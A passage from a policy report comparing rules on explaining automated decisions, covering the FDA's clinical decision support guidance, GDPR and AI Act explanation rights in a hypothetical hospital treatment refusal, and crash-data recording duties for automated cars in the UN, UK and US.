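Some software can't qualify for the exemption, however clear its explanations are. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is a device because the clinician has too little time to review the basis for it. Software that analyses images is also a device, so AsymMirai's readable last step would not exempt it. A tool that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking and blood test results may be exempt, but it is a device if it predicts them for the next 24 hours.

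The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. The main change, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), is that the agency will ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment. The FDA limits this to cases where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision is not a fundamental shift toward deregulation. A single recommendation isn't obviously more dangerous than a list, since radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses more often when it gave five options than when it gave a short answer.

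The exemption in effect lets developers avoid device regulation by making their software easier for clinicians to review, which gives them a reason to build something like a point score. But the guidance also accepts machine learning, and a black box that doesn't qualify for the exemption can still reach patients if the FDA authorises it as a device. Exempting software on this basis is questionable, because explanations haven't reliably stopped clinicians from following wrong advice in experiments. The FDA also warns that people over-rely on automated suggestions, especially when they are in a hurry.

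In 2024 the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published transparency principles for machine-learning software that counts as a medical device. The principles recommend telling users about a device's purpose, performance and limitations, and about its logic when that is available. They are voluntary, and they allow for devices whose logic nobody can explain.

### A patient refused treatment

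Suppose a hospital offers an expensive treatment only to patients whose predicted chance of benefiting is at least 40%, and a model gives one woman 34%. If the hospital is in the EU, her rights depend on who made the decision:

| How the hospital decided | Explanation under the GDPR | Explanation under Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Software refuses everyone below 40% | Yes | Not needed, because the GDPR already provides one |
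| A doctor signs the refusal but nearly always follows the score | Possibly | Possibly, if the use is in Annex III and the system isn't exempt |
| A doctor weighs the score against an examination | Probably not | Possibly, on the same conditions |

The GDPR may forbid the fully automated refusal. Such a decision, when based on health data, needs the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, as well as suitable safeguards. Without these, the refusal is unlawful even if the hospital explains it fully.

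It is uncertain whether a score counts as an automated decision when a doctor nearly always follows it. According to Arthur Cox's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects*, the CJEU held in an earlier case about the credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into or end a contract. A company that sells risk scores to a private hospital is in a similar position to the credit agency. But a public hospital may have no contract with the patient, and a hospital that runs its own model isn't relying on someone else's score.

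If the woman is entitled to an explanation, the hospital could tell her that the model used her age, kidney function and previous hospital stays, and that with a normal kidney result her score would have been 43%. She could then check the kidney result for a mistake or question how the model treats kidney disease. Her right to see her data and correct errors doesn't depend on who made the decision.

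But the hospital could also tell her that she would have qualified if she were ten years younger. This might be equally true, but she could do almost nothing with that information. The CJEU didn't specify in its ruling which counterfactual an organisation has to choose.

In the US, the FDA's guidance would give her no right to an explanation. If the software is exempt, her doctor should be able to see the basis for the score and could explain it to her. She can also request her medical record under US privacy law and check it for mistakes, but the record may not show how the model used the information in it.

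### What automated cars must record

The AI Act leaves cars mostly to the EU's separate vehicle-safety rules. The Digital Omnibus describes products covered by such rules as "for most purposes, not directly subject" to the Act. The vehicle rules will in time incorporate requirements that correspond to Articles 8 to 15, including those on instructions and human oversight. *Digital Omnibus on AI Enters into Force*, from the European transport body ERTICO, gives August 2028 as the start date for vehicle safety components. However, carmakers won't have to meet Article 13's requirements until the vehicle rules adopt them.

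The provisions that the vehicle rules will copy don't include Article 86. The article also excludes AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*. The AI Act therefore gives a pedestrian no right to an explanation from the company whose driverless car hit her.

UN Regulation No. 157 applies to cars that can keep themselves in a motorway lane while the driver does something else. Each car must have a recorder that logs when the system switches on or off, signals the driver to take over, is overridden by the driver, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Time stamps let investigators work out whether the person or the software was driving. The regulation doesn't require the recorder to store how the software classified what its sensors detected, so a log that met only these requirements would not have shown how Uber's software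 kept relabelling Elaine Herzberg.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company responsible for how each authorised self-driving car behaves. Ministers can require the company to collect and share data, and withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime. Cruise's incomplete account of its San Francisco crash shows why such a rule might be needed. The act also provides for inspectors to investigate incidents in order to reduce future risks, not to assign blame. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

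In the US, a standing order from NHTSA requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The version that took effect in June 2025 gave them five days to report the most serious crashes, including any in which someone died or the car hit a pedestrian. It covered crashes where the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company couldn't avoid reporting by having the software hand over control at the last moment. Reports include a written account of what happened, but companies can ask NHTSA to keep it confidential, so the public may learn that a crash happened without learning why.

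### Reasons compared with records

If an organisation must give reasons for a decision, the person affected can use them to contest it. But the organisation supplies the reasons itself, and the person usually can't check them. The woman in the Austrian case could tell that something was wrong only because the score she saw didn't fit the refusal.

A duty to keep data helps investigators who have the expertise and legal power to examine them. They can use the data to answer questions that nobody thought of when the car was designed, and to test what the company tells them. The data are of little direct use to an injured pedestrian, who may never see them and probably couldn't interpret them. The CJEU's approach to trade secrets combines the two duties to some extent, because a court or authority can examine information that the person herself can't see.

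Data-recording rules could favour readable designs more strongly than any current rule on explanations does. If a law required cars to store every detected object and predicted path, a modular system could comply easily. But the maker of a plain end-to-end model would have to add those outputs or persuade the regulator to accept another kind of record, such as the data needed to replay a crash.

Explaining a decision accurately also requires good records. To tell the woman with a score of 34% what would have changed it, the hospital needs the data it used and the version of the model that scored her. If it replaced the model in March and she asks in June, running her data through the new version would produce a counterfactual for a model that wasn't used in her refusal.
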